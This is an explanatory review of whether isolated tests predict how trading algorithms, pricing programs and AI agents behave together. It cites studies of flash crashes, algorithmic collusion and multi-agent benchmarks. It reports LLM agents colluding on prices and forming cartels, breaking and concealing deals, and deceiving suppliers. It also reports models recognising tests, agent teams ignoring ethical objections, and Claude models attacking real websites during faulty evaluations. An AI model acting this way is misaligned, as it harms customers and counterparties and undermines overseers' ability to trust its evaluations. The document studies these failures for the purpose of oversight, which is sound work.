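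Designers can instead add the market's response to trades themselves. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* describes a simulator that uses two years of data on four American shares. It includes a rule by which past trades push later trades in the opposite direction, with an effect that fades over time. As expected, the price then rises during a large purchase and partly falls back afterwards. The rule makes the simulator more useful, but reproducing this pattern is not an independent test of the simulator, because the designers chose the rule to produce it.

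An independent test needs records of real large orders, which are hard to get. Public market data show child orders but not which of them belong to the same parent order. *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025) reports that the simulated price reversed about 20 percent of its move after a large order, but acknowledges that this figure could not be verified for its market without such records. Brokers have these records, but they mostly cover ordinary days, and a tester looking for disorder needs data from unusual ones.

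### Simulating how a crash spreads

*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) models how flash crashes spread. Investment funds in the model borrow money to buy shares, and many hold the same ones. When prices fall, a fund may have to sell shares to keep its borrowing within a limit. Its sales lower the prices of everything it holds, which can force other funds to sell too.

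The researchers first checked a version of their model with one fund and one share. They made the fund sell in roughly the way the E-mini seller did in May 2010, and the price crashed and recovered. The model also matched several statistical patterns common in real markets, but it did not reproduce the long period of volatility that followed the real crash. This check did not test the network of funds and shares, which the researchers generated at random.

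In that network, spreading investments across many shares protected funds that had borrowed little, but it gave distress more ways to spread when funds had borrowed heavily. Paulin and colleagues estimate that, in the fastest cases, 80 percent of the eventual crashes had begun within about five minutes of the first. They conclude that precautions may work better than intervention during the crash.

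More surprisingly, when funds borrowed heavily, having similar holdings sometimes made the system safer. The researchers traced this to how the funds divided their money. When most funds put their largest investments in the same few shares, other shares received little money, and a crash in one of those was less likely to spread. The effect disappeared when each fund invested equal amounts in every share, so a tester who assumed equal amounts, as in many earlier models, would have missed it.

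### Markets full of language models

Recent simulators use language models as traders, which, unlike the simple traders of 2019, can read news and rumours. In the simulator from *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), the model decides whether to buy or sell, and conventional rules set the order's price. Its designers checked the results against stylised facts and one known market anomaly. TwinMarket, which adds a social network that spreads rumours, reproduces extreme returns and boom-and-bust cycles, according to the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025).

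*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with human traders. It repeats a classic experiment in which people trade an asset of known value and often produce a bubble anyway. In some of the markets, all 20 traders were copies of the same model. The models mostly kept the price near the asset's value, and their strategies varied less than people's do, so they make poor substitutes for human traders, at least in that setting. Someone who wants to know how a market of language models would behave has less reason to worry about that mismatch and more reason to worry about the lack of variety.

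In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios to measure how similar their decisions were. They removed the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value could explain. The remainder was correlated across models, and more strongly among the more capable ones. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies, so buying from several suppliers might not reduce the correlation much.

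Independent errors largely cancel out as the number of traders grows, but shared errors do not. If each trader's error has variance *σ*² and the average correlation between errors is *ρ*, the average error of *N* traders has a variance of

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second remains. In this experiment, the second term was 0.010, so adding more models could never remove about half the variance of a single model's error (0.021).

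The researchers then let some of the models trade in a simulated market. When the models had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as they replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when all the models read commentary that undervalued the share by 25 to 30 percent, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders.

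Ross and colleagues did not fit this market to real trading data, and they say the effect could be stronger or weaker in real markets. The most capable model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also well behind the best models now available. But the basic measurement does not depend on the simulated market. Even a thorough test of a single model cannot show how its errors compare with another model's.

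### How many others are there?

A simple calculation shows why this matters for a crash. Suppose that whenever a share falls 1 percent, a certain algorithm sells enough to lower it by another 0.3 percent. That further fall triggers more selling. If *n* such algorithms are trading, an initial fall of 1 percent grows to

1 + 0.3*n* + (0.3*n*)² + (0.3*n*)³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.3*n*) percent,

as long as 0.3*n* is less than 1.

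| Similar algorithms in the market | Total fall when they respond to each other | Fall in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | No finite limit | 1% |

With four algorithms, each round of selling is 20 percent larger than the last. Ten rounds after the initial shock, the total would reach 32 percent. In practice, something would stop the selling, such as new buyers, a trading halt or the algorithms running out of shares.

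The replay is a recording, so it shows a 1 percent fall every time. The "simulation tests" at some of the firms the FCA reviewed are also recordings. A careful firm could still notice in a replay that its algorithm sells after every fall, and could use a simulated market to estimate the 0.3. But a small error in that estimate can greatly change the predicted fall. With three algorithms, a true figure of 0.27 would give a total fall of about 5 percent, and 0.33 would give 100 percent. The neural simulators' estimates of the response to AMD orders were off by a factor of at least four.

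*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found a similar threshold with simulated language-model agents. Wang and Saxena recorded how often a DeepSeek model chose to sell after price changes of different sizes, and created agents that followed these choices. Each agent had 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders in the simulation bought when the price fell below the share's true value.

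A sale by an outside trader lowered the price by 2.6 percent when no agents were present. The price fell at least 5 percent in 32 percent of runs with 200 agents and in 94 percent of runs with 300. A larger outside sale lowered the price by 9.2 percent without agents, by 13.8 percent with 200 agents, by 17.3 percent with 400 and by 23.7 percent with 800. The fall stayed limited, whereas in the simple calculation it grows without limit, partly because each agent had few shares to sell and other traders bought as the price fell.

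The numbers depend on the simulated market, which Wang and Saxena did not fit to a real order book. When demand from the traders who bought below true value was doubled, the smaller outside sale lowered the price by only 2.2 percent, even with 400 agents. The results also depended on the model, since agents that followed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did not sell in response to price changes alone and made neither fall worse.

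So an algorithm can pass or fail the same test depending on how many similar algorithms share its market. A firm could add copies of its own algorithm to a simulated market until prices collapsed. In the simple calculation, it would find that the market can hold at most three before prices collapse, but it would not learn how many rivals already run something similar. An exchange could make a better guess, but only a guess, because it sees everyone's orders but not their code. The number of similar algorithms could also change the day after the test, and so could the 0.3 if the algorithms adjust to one another, as pricing algorithms do when they learn to keep prices high.

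## Pricing and trading algorithms that learn from one another

German petrol stations must disclose their prices, so researchers can look up what each station charged and when. In 2017, software that learns from past sales and sets prices by itself became widely available to these stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the price records to study how the software affected margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs. In areas with two or three competing stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

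An owner who tested the software against a rival who wasn't using it would therefore have seen no effect, and a regulator watching that test would have had nothing to object to.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, report in an article with the same title that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent on average. In two- and three-station markets where every station adopted, margins rose by almost 40 percent relative to markets where none did. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave a lower figure of 30 percent in an advertisement for a talk by Ershov. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase, so the software probably did not raise margins just by better estimating what drivers would pay.

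The main weakness is that nobody publishes which stations use the software, so the researchers inferred it from abrupt changes in four aspects of a station's pricing: how often it changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017. Because stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether it would adopt.

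Random mistakes in this classification would tend to hide an effect, not create one. A bigger worry is that two stations that began watching each other closely for some other reason could look like adopters, because one of the four habits is how quickly a station responds to rivals. The timing and the use of brand-level adoption make this less likely but can't rule it out. The researchers also don't know whether competing stations bought the same product, and Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to find out.

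After all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. If rivals match every cut immediately, a cut wins few customers. High prices can also arise without the threat of matched cuts. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* shows in theory that faster price-setting can raise everyone's prices without collusion. In that model, prices can rise even if only one firm has the better technology, but this fits poorly with the evidence from stations that adopted alone.

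### Programs that learn to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed how collusion can arise without anyone programming it. Two simple learning programs competed in a simulated market, with no way to communicate and no information about demand.

Each program used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates. A row stands for the two prices charged in the previous round, a column for a price the program could charge now, and each entry for the long-run profit it expects from that choice. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updates one entry:

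new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just earned + *δ* × best estimate in the next row).

Here *α* controls how fast the program learns, and *δ*, which was 0.95, controls how much weight it gives later profit. The programs start by choosing prices at random and experiment less over time.

The programs' profits were 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one to lower its price for a single round. Its rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then returned to their earlier level, usually within five to seven rounds. When the starting price was 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13 percent regardless of the size of the forced cut, and the first program's long-run profit fell by 3 to 4 percent. Forced cuts were unprofitable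 more than 95 percent of the time.

In the researchers' main setting, the profit gain was 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

### Slow learners and bad learners

These programs learn slowly. In one typical setting they took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years for a shop that changes its price every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's goals, and only if competitors commit to the same algorithm.

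Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start rising long before learning is complete, and that firms can train their programs in advance. But when they split up trained pairs and matched each program with one it had not trained with, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

An interaction test that briefly paired a trained program with a new opponent would show fairly competitive prices, but the same two programs could be colluding by the time the certificate was issued.

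Another objection is that the high prices may come from poor exploration. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple example from earlier research. Two identical programs with no randomness always try lower prices at the same time, so neither ever observes what it would gain by undercutting the other. Each could work well against a different rival.

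When Calvano and colleagues removed their programs' memory of past prices, which made punishment impossible, most of the extra profit disappeared. In the main experiments, each program also came within about 1 percent of the best possible profit against its rival's final strategy, so the programs weren't badly trained.

Other programs seem to raise prices by mistake. The survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms (2026)* describes an experiment with memoryless Q-learning programs. Prices were competitive when the programs learned what every possible price would have earned, but too high when they learned only from the price they had charged and drew faulty conclusions from it. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices (2026)* reports a similar problem among sellers who fit the wrong model of demand and then charge the price that is best under that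 model. It also examines the effect in a demand model based on American rental housing.

Customers pay too much whether pricing programs keep prices high by punishing price cuts or overcharge by mistake. A tester can detect punishment by forcing a price cut and watching the response, but this test misses programs that overcharge by mistake because they don't punish price cuts.

### Traders who hold back

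Slow learning matters less in financial markets, because at ten rounds a second, 850,000 rounds take about 24 hours of trading. Calvano and colleagues make the same general point but warn that their model of shops doesn't apply directly to trading, partly because traders usually have less power over prices.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) models a market in which several speculators have private information about an asset's value. A speculator who trades heavily on this information moves the price and reveals the information, which leaves less profit for the others. As a group, the speculators would earn more if each traded less heavily. Q-learning programs put in the speculators' place learned to do this without any agreement or communication.

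The programs reached this outcome in two ways. In the first, each program trades lightly as long as the others seem to. If the price moves so far that one of them has probably traded heavily, they all trade heavily for a while, which punishes the offender. This works only when the price reveals what the speculators are doing, which requires little random trading and enough investors who trade without regard to the information.

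The second route is a shared flaw in learning, which the researchers call over-pruning. A program trades heavily, loses money through bad luck and gives up on the strategy, even though it would have been profitable on average. If all the programs learn this way, they all end up trading too cautiously. A firm that tested one of them on its own might well mistake this for prudence.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without an agreement. This is a serious legal point, since American law generally requires evidence of communication. Economists often use "collusion" to mean high prices sustained by rewards and punishments, which describes the first route but not the second. The finding that the programs earn extra profit in a less competitive market doesn't depend on what the behavior is called. A more important limitation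 is that the evidence comes from simulations, so it doesn't show whether real trading firms' programs behave this way.

### Language models as shopkeepers

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; last revised August 2026) used nearly the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues but gave the models only 300 rounds.

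The researchers first tested five models, each setting prices as the only seller. Only GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs. They then had two GPT-4 agents compete. Each agent saw its own costs, sales and profits, both sellers' recent prices, and notes it had written to itself in the previous round. It didn't know the demand formula or that its competitor was a program. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

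The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. One version of the instructions said that a seller who undercuts its competitor usually sells more. Agents given this version charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 rounds. Agents given another version, which repeated the importance of profit, charged even more and earned close to the monopoly profit. The model that did best on its own therefore overcharged when it was put with other agents, and how much it overcharged depended on a harmless-looking sentence in its instructions.

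The agents' plans mentioned price wars in only 239 of about 88,000 sentences, nearly always with the aim of avoiding one. To check whether such notes affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. Notes about undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount.

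These results also held up fairly well when the two agents had different instructions. Both still charged more than the competitive price, though the agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more than its rival. Both agents ran on GPT-4, so this only partly answers the objection that collusion needs identical competitors. The same researchers later found the tendency to varying degrees in Claude and Gemini models.

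Newer models can still earn profits above the competitive level. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79. Profits averaged 43 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and 60 percent in the median run.

Two simple safeguards look unpromising. Telling GPT-4 agents to prefer early profit to later profit should make future retaliation less of a deterrent, but it left the average price at 1.69, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. Asking a model whether it would collude is no better, because ChatGPT answered that it would not.

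### Measuring one seller's regret

None of these tests of a single program predicted how it would behave when interacting with other programs. Regulators would benefit from a property that they could check one seller at a time and that would still guarantee competitive prices, and the best candidate is low regret.

Regret is the extra profit a seller could have made by choosing differently, given what everyone else did. Suppose two sellers each charge $10 for a product that costs them $4, and each sells 50 a day and makes a $300 profit. If one had charged $9 while the other stayed at $10, it would have sold 80 and made $400, so its regret is at least $100 a day. A seller who keeps passing up that $100 is either colluding or bad at setting prices.

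This calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, as a backtest does. That is a defect in a backtest, but it is useful here because a seller can't then justify keeping prices high by fear of retaliation.

There are two main versions. *External regret* compares the seller's profit with what it would have made by charging one fixed price throughout. *Calibrated regret* allows a different correction for each price the seller used, such as "charge $9 whenever you charged $10, but keep the $7 days as they were". If *p*ₜ is the price in round *t*, *u*ₜ(*p*) the profit that price *p* would have brought in that round, and *σ* a rule that replaces each price with another, calibrated regret over *T* rounds is

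max over *σ* of (1/*T*) Σₜ [*u*ₜ(*σ*(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)].

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) show in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* why the stricter version is needed. In their example, two sellers collude at a price of 0.66, but one of them can recognise buyers who won't pay much and charges them 0.30. No single price would have earned that seller more, so it has no external regret. It does have calibrated regret, because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 every time it charged 0.66.

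Their audit works on one seller's records:

1. The seller's program logs each price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability with which it chose each possible price.
2. The auditor uses the rounds in which the program happened to try other prices to estimate what those prices would have sold. If the program tried $9 with a probability of one in twenty, each sale at $9 counts twenty times.
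3. The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's costs, so it calculates regret for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest result.
4. The seller passes if that figure is below a set threshold.

The method assumes that the seller's cost stays constant, that demand never rises with price, and that the program has some chance of trying every price. Known algorithms can achieve low calibrated regret whatever their competitors do, so the standard is fair to each seller. If every seller meets it, prices approach what Hartline and colleagues count as competition, an equilibrium in which no seller could gain by changing a price while the others' behaviour stayed the same.

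Hartline and colleagues want sellers to pass the audit continually on live data. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could instead test algorithms in simulated scenarios before use and flag any that punish price cuts. Hartline and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and a program could behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did for emissions. The audit avoids both problems, but it can't begin until the algorithm is dealing with real customers.

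### The 2025 refinement

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that a seller try every possible price, which few shops would accept. For prices the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the sales that would give the seller the highest regret while still fitting the data. The seller passes if its regret is still low.

Even with this refinement, the audit can pass a colluding seller. If a colluding seller charges $10 and its true cost is $4, but the auditor considers any cost up to $8 plausible, the seller may look like an honest one with a cost of $7. When the researchers tested Q-learning programs that had settled on high prices, the audit caught them if the range of plausible costs was narrow and passed them if it was wide. A regulator would therefore have to investigate what the product costs to supply.

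The researchers also stress that the audit measures one run of an algorithm. A pass shows only how a seller has behaved so far in a particular market, though a buyer of the software might assume it shows more.

### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues modeled a market in which only one seller meets the standard. The incumbent deploys a low-regret program, and a newcomer then chooses its own pricing rule, knowing that the incumbent's program will adapt to it.

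A simplified example shows how this leads to high prices. Suppose one customer a day buys from the cheaper seller, will pay up to $100, and costs nothing to serve. Each day the newcomer charges either $100 or $45, with equal probability, whatever the incumbent does. The incumbent could earn $44 a day by charging $44 and always winning the customer. But its program learns to charge $99, which wins the customer on half of the days and earns $49.50 a day on average. The newcomer sells on its $45 days and earns an average of $22.50 a day. The customer pays $72 on average, whereas full competition would have brought the price close to zero.

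The newcomer can't be threatening anyone, because its prices don't depend on the incumbent's. The incumbent is making as much money as it can, so it would pass the audit. The newcomer would fail, because with the incumbent at $99 it could have made $98 a day by charging $98. But the incumbent's program would soon have undercut that price, so the newcomer's rule is sensible.

The various results are compatible, because they assume different things:

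| Source | What the sellers do | Other assumptions | Resulting prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartline and colleagues, 2024 | All have low calibrated regret | Constant costs, a fixed list of possible prices | Competitive |
| Hartline and colleagues, 2025 | Both have low external regret, but one manipulates a rival that favours prices with good past averages | Two sellers, stable demand, no private information | Too high in a lasting share of rounds |
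| Arunachaleswaran and colleagues | One has low regret of either kind, and the other earns at least what random pricing would | Two sellers, one commits first, total demand does not depend on price | A fixed share of the monopoly price, at least about 74 percent in numerical tests |
| Arunachaleswaran and colleagues | Both use low-regret programs that favour prices with good past averages | Two sellers, and the cheaper one gets every sale | Competitive |

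An auditor can thus check each seller separately for low calibrated regret, but competitive prices are guaranteed only if every seller has it. Hartline and colleagues would not count the newcomer's success as a failure of their audit, since the audit would catch the newcomer. That is a fair defence of a rule that binds every seller, but it is little help to a customer whose supplier is certified when the supplier's competitor is not.

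A market could be unstable even if it were full of sellers with low regret. In the crash of May 2010, a market maker that withdrew its quotes probably lost less than it would have by staying, given what everyone else was doing. It and the others that withdrew would therefore have had low regret.

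## Tests of AI agents that deal with one another

Developers have mostly tested AI agents one at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that AI systems were "developed and tested in isolation" although they would soon deal with each other. Since then, researchers have built tests in which agents trade, compete or work in teams. Only a few of these tests also score the same models alone, and without that score nobody can tell whether an isolated test would have predicted the result.

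In studies that tested agents both alone and together, an agent's profit when alone was a rough guide to its profit among competitors, but its safety when alone was a poor guide to the safety of a team.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three types of failure by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, their goals partly differ, and they reach a result that could have been better for some without being worse for any. In collusion, they cooperate where people want them to compete, as the German petrol stations' pricing software may have done.

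The case of the two booksellers would count as a conflict in this broad sense, since neither could expect to sell the book for $23 million. The crash of May 2010 doesn't fit any one type. Hammond and colleagues use it to illustrate two risk factors: the connections between agents and the feedback loops that arise when agents adapt to each other.

In their own experiment on miscoordination, they trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. A second model described each road scene in words, and the two copies chose what to do. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised copies failed in 31 of 40.

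Each specialised copy would presumably have passed a driving test in its own country. Better training on the local rules would have raised its score and made the clash more certain. But the researchers chose rules that were bound to clash, so the experiment shows that this failure is possible, not that it is common. They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating, except where there is no time to talk.

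### The same model alone and in a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to a single AI agent and to teams of agents built from the same model. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models used in most of the tests. Ten tasks involved writing a business proposal, such as a plan for a regional bank to raise its profits. The other two involved writing software. One was a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the other was a news recommender for a site where false stories drew the most views. In every task, the business goal conflicted with an ethical one.

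Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Their proposals scored 0.48 lower on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more requests, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but about 78 percent of the gap remained when the researchers left out the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also gave the teams lower marks, an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

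The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, did that job without considering the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents with broader roles objected by e-mail, but the other agents ignored their objections and then stopped writing to them.

With a newer model, Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on the proposals and the sepsis task. On the news task, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, although one of them, GPT-5-mini, had trouble even sending e-mails in the right format. So a team is not always less safe than its members, and the question is whether a tester could predict when it will be.

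In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this on the two software tasks with five Claude models. Their basic team had one manager and eight programmers who could not message each other. They ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

The sepsis program had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Even a program that treated only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95 percent target, and nobody else would have cost $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to give up one goal to meet the other. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught or, for the news task, the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

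| Model | Team's shortfall on sepsis | Team's shortfall on news |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 14 points |

The shortfall is the difference between a single agent's safety score and the team's. For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, a shortfall of 59 points means that the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's program did. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest shortfall. A buyer who tested teams only on news would have picked it as the safest model for a hospital team. So even a test of a team can fail to predict how a similar team will behave on another task.

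### Nobody's job

Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the shortfall on diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

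This is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers observed the three behaviours without controlling them, and the model that read the transcripts had information about how each run had ended. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only about a sixth of the difference.

This fits the definition of an interaction failure because each programmer could deliver the part it had been asked for and still contribute to a dangerous program. The failure would also have been easy to catch by running the finished program on the training data and counting the missed patients. Similarly, a tester at Citigroup only had to follow one absurd order through to a dummy exchange.

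Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to consider safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change anyone's code.

The effect of a team's structure is less clear. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that, with a small Llama model, changing only the order in which the same agents acted changed the approval rate by up to 59 percentage points. But Shen and colleagues tried 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents each and found that structure made only a modest difference. Order probably matters more in a chain, where each agent acts on the previous one's answer, than in a group that exchanges e-mails over several rounds. A certificate for a chain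 of agents would at least have to state the order in which they act.

### Agents that come to agree

Some safety proposals use several AI agents as independent checks on a decision. Suppose each of three of these agents misses a dangerous plan one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they always end up agreeing, they miss it about one time in ten, which is no better than using one agent.

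Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured how far discussion reduces the variety of agents' opinions. They paired each group run with a run in which the same agents worked alone. The agents lost 44 percent of their variance in opinion even when working alone. Without the solo runs, the researchers would have attributed that loss to discussion.

The groups ended with less variety than the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent that held an opinion ended up on the same side. Ross and colleagues had found that trading models' errors were correlated even when each model answered alone. A panel of models may therefore start out less independent than it looks and then lose more independence when the models talk to one another.

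### A market of shoppers and restaurants

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, nearly all of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. A customer agent might have to find a restaurant that serves crispy flautas and has live music. It searches a directory, messages restaurants, receives offers and pays for one. If the meal meets every requirement, the customer gains the meal's value minus the price paid. Otherwise, it loses the money it paid. The researchers set the meal's value at twice the average price.

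Because the researchers wrote the menus, they could calculate the best possible result and compare the agents with it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that result when the directory gave them the three best matches. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, and longer lists of results lowered performance further. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

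Every model also favoured the first offer to arrive. Customer agents accepted it 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever took the third. These agents chose mostly by arrival time, whereas an exchange gives priority to the best price.

A tester could easily have missed the agents' habit of accepting the first offer to arrive. The stronger models showed almost no preference for the first business in a list of search results, so a test that presented three offers side by side would probably have found nothing wrong. Testing an agent alone could reveal the habit if scripted offers arrived one after another, but it would not show the effect on a market, where restaurants would gain more by answering faster than by improving the food or lowering the price. Bansal and colleagues predict that businesses would compete on speed, but did not observe this because the businesses in their market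 did not learn from experience.

These are 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly. The researchers did not test each customer agent against scripted businesses, so we can't tell from their results how well such a test would have predicted the results in the market.

### Vending machines, alone and side by side

The company Andon Labs does run the same models alone and together. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the final bank balance. In the arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for models from three developers:

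| Model | Alone (average of six runs) | In the arena (four games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

The solo scores predicted the winner, GPT-6 Sol, which took three of the four games. The other two models swapped places in the ranking, but a difference of $164 over four games means very little. The solo scores were less useful for predicting how much less each model would make in competition. Opus 5.5 ended with 12 percent less than it had made alone, and the other two with about a quarter less.

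In an earlier round, in July 2026, the top two models ranked differently alone and in the arena. Alone, Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 and GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619. In the arena, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly ahead, with about $7,400 against $7,000, and a third model, Kimi K3, made about $3,200. Andon Labs gives a margin of error of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5's solo average, so either ranking of the top two could be due to chance. Solo scores may identify a much stronger competitor, but they can't be expected to rank two similar ones.

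They also provide little information about how an agent treats its rivals. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the July round, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and did not mention this for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut its prices. Anthropic had announced a few days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models. Both findings could be right, because Anthropic used standard audit scenarios, and an agent can break a deal with a competitor only in a test that includes one.

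Whether agents collude also depends on the model. In September, none of the three models colluded, though all three deceived suppliers. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one of the three to propose fixing prices. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Language models in earlier pricing experiments had also tended to collude, to varying degrees.

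Other agents' mistakes can also change how an agent behaves. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Claude Coke*, simulated an economy of small firms run by agents, in which poor coordination put many firms out of business. They found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, and that the available ways to recover them were often harmful. A test of one agent in a profitable firm would not create that pressure.

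### Agents that recognise a test

An ordinary trading program treats recorded and live prices alike unless somebody has programmed it to tell them apart. A language model, however, may work out from the scenario that it is in a test. Developers now discuss signs of this in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's capabilities and safety tests at release. Andon Labs found such signs in Fable 5, whose written reasoning identified its vending business as a simulation.

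An agent that recognises it is being tested could distort the result by behaving better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it treats the exercise as a game. In the second case, a developer might argue that the bad behaviour doesn't count. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs rejects this argument because nobody has established that models distinguish a benchmark from real business as reliably as people distinguish a video game from real life.

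Passing a certification test therefore shows how the agent behaves when it may believe it is being tested. Test recognition also complicates comparisons between one agent and a group. A simulated market needs many artificial customers, suppliers and rivals, and any of them could reveal that the market is simulated. If agents recognise group tests more easily than solo tests, part of the measured difference between the two would come from recognition rather than interaction.

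### Tests that reach the real world

An agent is more dangerous when it mistakes a real system for a test than when it makes the opposite mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the open internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and an unreleased research model attacked other organisations' systems. The same outside partner had built all the tests.

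In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

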